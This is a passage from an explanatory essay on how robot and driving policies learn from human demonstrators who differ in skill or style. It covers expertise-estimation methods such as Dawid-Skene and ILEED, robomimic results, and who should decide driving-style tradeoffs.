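But the common tests contain little disagreement to preserve. Datres and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations in five standard simulated datasets contained between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct ways of acting in a typical situation, compared with up to 2.3 for the tissue grasps. The results of Pan and colleagues therefore show that variety isn't why newer policies do well on these tests, but not that averaging is safe when experts do disagree.

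One good way to do a task is enough until something blocks it, as when a truck that has learned to pass only on the left finds a van parked there. But keeping many ways open can also cause failures. On two simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes each, the policies of Datres and colleagues found nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37 to 52% of the time, partly because some of their paths fell between two routes. A car that replans ten times a second would also need to stick to one side once it had started to pass.

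### Estimating who is reliable

If the disagreement comes from unequal skill, developers can try to work out whom to trust. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. One of their examples used five anaesthetists who had rated 45 patients' fitness for an anaesthetic on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the correct ratings, so the method estimates them and the anaesthetists' error rates together:

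1. Take the most common rating for each patient as a first guess.
2. Estimate how often each anaesthetist departs from these guesses, and in which direction.
3. Work out the ratings again, giving more weight to the anaesthetists who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat until the answers stop changing.

Suppose one triage nurse is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and urgent and non-urgent cases are equally common. The first says a patient is urgent and the others say he can wait. The odds that he is urgent are 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so weighting the nurses by accuracy labels him urgent despite the majority. This assumes that the nurses make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker nurses learned the same wrong rule, they will repeatedly agree with each other, and a method that estimates accuracy from agreement may rate the best nurse as the unreliable one.

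Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, apply a similar idea to demonstrations. Their method, ILEED, gives each person an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1. When there is a fixed list of N possible actions, the chance that the person takes action a in situation s is

π_person(a | s) = ρ·π(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / N

where π is the policy the program is trying to learn. If that policy brakes 95% of the time and the only alternative is to keep speed, a driver with ρ = 0.8 brakes 86% of the time and one with ρ = 0.2 brakes 59% of the time. The program looks for the policy and expertise levels that best explain everyone's actions. It needs to know who gave each demonstration, but not how good anyone is.

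ILEED can estimate skill from behaviour alone. Beliaev and colleagues divided players from about 10 million online chess games into five groups by rating. ILEED was not given the ratings or the rules of chess, but it ranked the groups correctly by skill. In a simulated test, it learned from three demonstrators, each skilled at one of three tasks and nearly random at the others. The policy it learned scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

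However, the formula treats a lack of skill as randomness and cannot represent a second good technique. Suppose the data cover only the obstacle, and 60 drivers pass it on the left and 40 on the right. The best fit is then a policy that always passes on the left, with an expertise near 1 for the 60 and near 0 for the 40. A careful driver who always passes on the right would be rated like someone who steers at random.

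### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Much of the evidence on unequal demonstrators comes from robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) published with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six operators of varying skill each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by remote control, and the researchers sorted them into two "worse", two "okay" and two "better" operators. These are success rates for placing a square nut on a rod in simulation, with behavioural cloning and with ILEED:

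| Operators | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Skill mattered, since 100 demonstrations from the two better operators were more useful than 200 from the other four. But adding the weaker operators' demonstrations still helped, and with all six operators ILEED made no difference. At the time, a developer could reasonably have concluded that they should collect demonstrations from everyone and not worry much about sorting them by skill.

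Later work suggests that advice is too simple. *Learning from the Best* (2026) selects individual demonstrations by how smooth the movements are, whoever made them. It reports that training on 50 of robomimic's 300 demonstrations of a two-armed transport task improved success by 16% over using them all. For hanging a tool, training on half of the demonstrations beat using the full set by 8%. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports a similar gain when people who weren't robot experts taught a real arm to open a microwave. Dropping the lowest-quality 40% of each person's demonstrations consistently improved the policy.

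Even good operators have bad attempts, so it makes sense to sort attempts as well as people. But smoothness is a risky test of skill in other trades. When a truck driver brakes sharply to avoid a child, a smoothness filter might discard the attempt because the movement was jerky.

### Weighting by outcome

It would be safer to give more weight to the experts whose work turns out well. Physical Intelligence's RECAP does something like this for a robot's individual actions. For people, it is difficult to get enough outcomes to do this.

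Suppose one surgeon has complications in 5% of operations and another in 15%, close to the difference between the best and worst groups in Michigan. After 20 operations each, the worse surgeon still has about a one-in-five chance of having had no more complications than the better one. A hospital may also send its most difficult patients to its best surgeon, whose results then look worse than they should. Truckers' crashes are much rarer than surgical complications, so giving more weight to truckers with fewer crashes would mostly favor those who had been lucky.

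The program also can't use outcomes to choose between two methods that work equally well. If both groups of drivers get past the obstacle safely every time, they get the same weight and the program averages them again.

### Separate rewards for separate styles

When people differ in style, developers can train a separate reward for each style. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this for "aggressive" driving, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following. To find situations where style matters, they used cases where drivers had taken over because the car was too aggressive or too cautious. From these situations they built a set of 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, and they rewarded a model for planning paths close to the recorded ones.

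Five professional annotators then compared plans for 199 clips without knowing which model had made them. They judged the retrained model at least as good as the original at matching the style in 75.2% of comparisons. A model given ordinary further training on the same clips scored 65.3%. The difference suggests that the reward helped, but the figures are hard to interpret because ties count in the new model's favour, so an unchanged model would score 100%. Li and colleagues also picked clips where the original had clearly missed the style, and averaged the scores without reporting how far the annotators agreed.

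The annotators judged which path was more aggressive, and they may have been good at it, but nobody asked them whether a car should drive that way.

Muslimani and colleagues trained both an aggressive and a timid reward for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 118 comparisons. The aggressive cars tried to overtake more and finished higher than the timid ones, but they also hit other cars and left the track more often. The aggressive reward had a large bonus for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, partly because the labels came from counts of such events, with more collisions counting as more aggressive. This is harmless in a game, but it shows that a style label can remove a safety rule. Developers of real cars would need to set a fixed penalty for collisions before letting anyone's preferences adjust the rest of the reward.

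### Resolve it, keep it or pass it on

Researchers disagree about what to do with the disagreement that remains.

Some researchers want to resolve disagreement between experts, because a machine has to do one thing at a time and can't learn much from contradictory labels. Moosavi and colleagues had one person go through all the annotators' marks and produce a final version. They did this twice, counting a speed change as a separate manoeuvre at 5 miles per hour under the strict standard and at 10 under the easy one. The strict version contained about twice as many manoeuvres. Someone can always produce a single answer, but it will depend on a threshold that the original annotators never agreed on.

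Others want to keep the disagreement in the data. Gooding and Mansoor cite the linguist Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm, who argues that a single true answer is neither practical nor necessary in subjective tasks. In their own experiment, they trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. The most accurate model learned from a mix of easy and contested comparisons, and the least accurate learned only from the most contested. If this carries over to physical work, developers shouldn't throw out every case that divides the experts.

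When experts disagree, what a machine should do depends on why. If half of them think a pedestrian is about to step into the road, the car should slow down, because they disagree about a fact and one possibility is serious. If half would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the car should pick a side, because slowing down doesn't help. These cases look the same if a program stores only "50% agreement", so developers need to record who gave each label and, if possible, why.

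The remaining option is to give the decision to someone with the authority to make it. In hospitals, for example, a nurse and a junior doctor who disagree about a patient call a senior doctor. When a truck is moving at motorway speed, there is no time to ask, so someone has to decide in advance.

The choice between safe driving styles affects people outside the car as well as passengers. Passengers are the obvious people to make it, since they sit through the ride, and some of the Tesla owners complained that the car didn't drive like them. But in one of Li and colleagues' examples, the retrained car moves into the oncoming lane to pass vulnerable road users while a vehicle is coming the other way. The passenger saves a few seconds, and the people outside the car share the risk without being able to object.

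Regulators could sensibly set the limits using crash data, experienced drivers could judge which behaviour within those limits is competent, and passengers could choose among the options that remain. Drivers' long practice gives them a strong claim to be heard on competence, but no special claim to decide how to weigh a cyclist's comfort against a passenger's time. If a company never makes that choice openly, the drivers who supplied most of its training data will have made it unintentionally.
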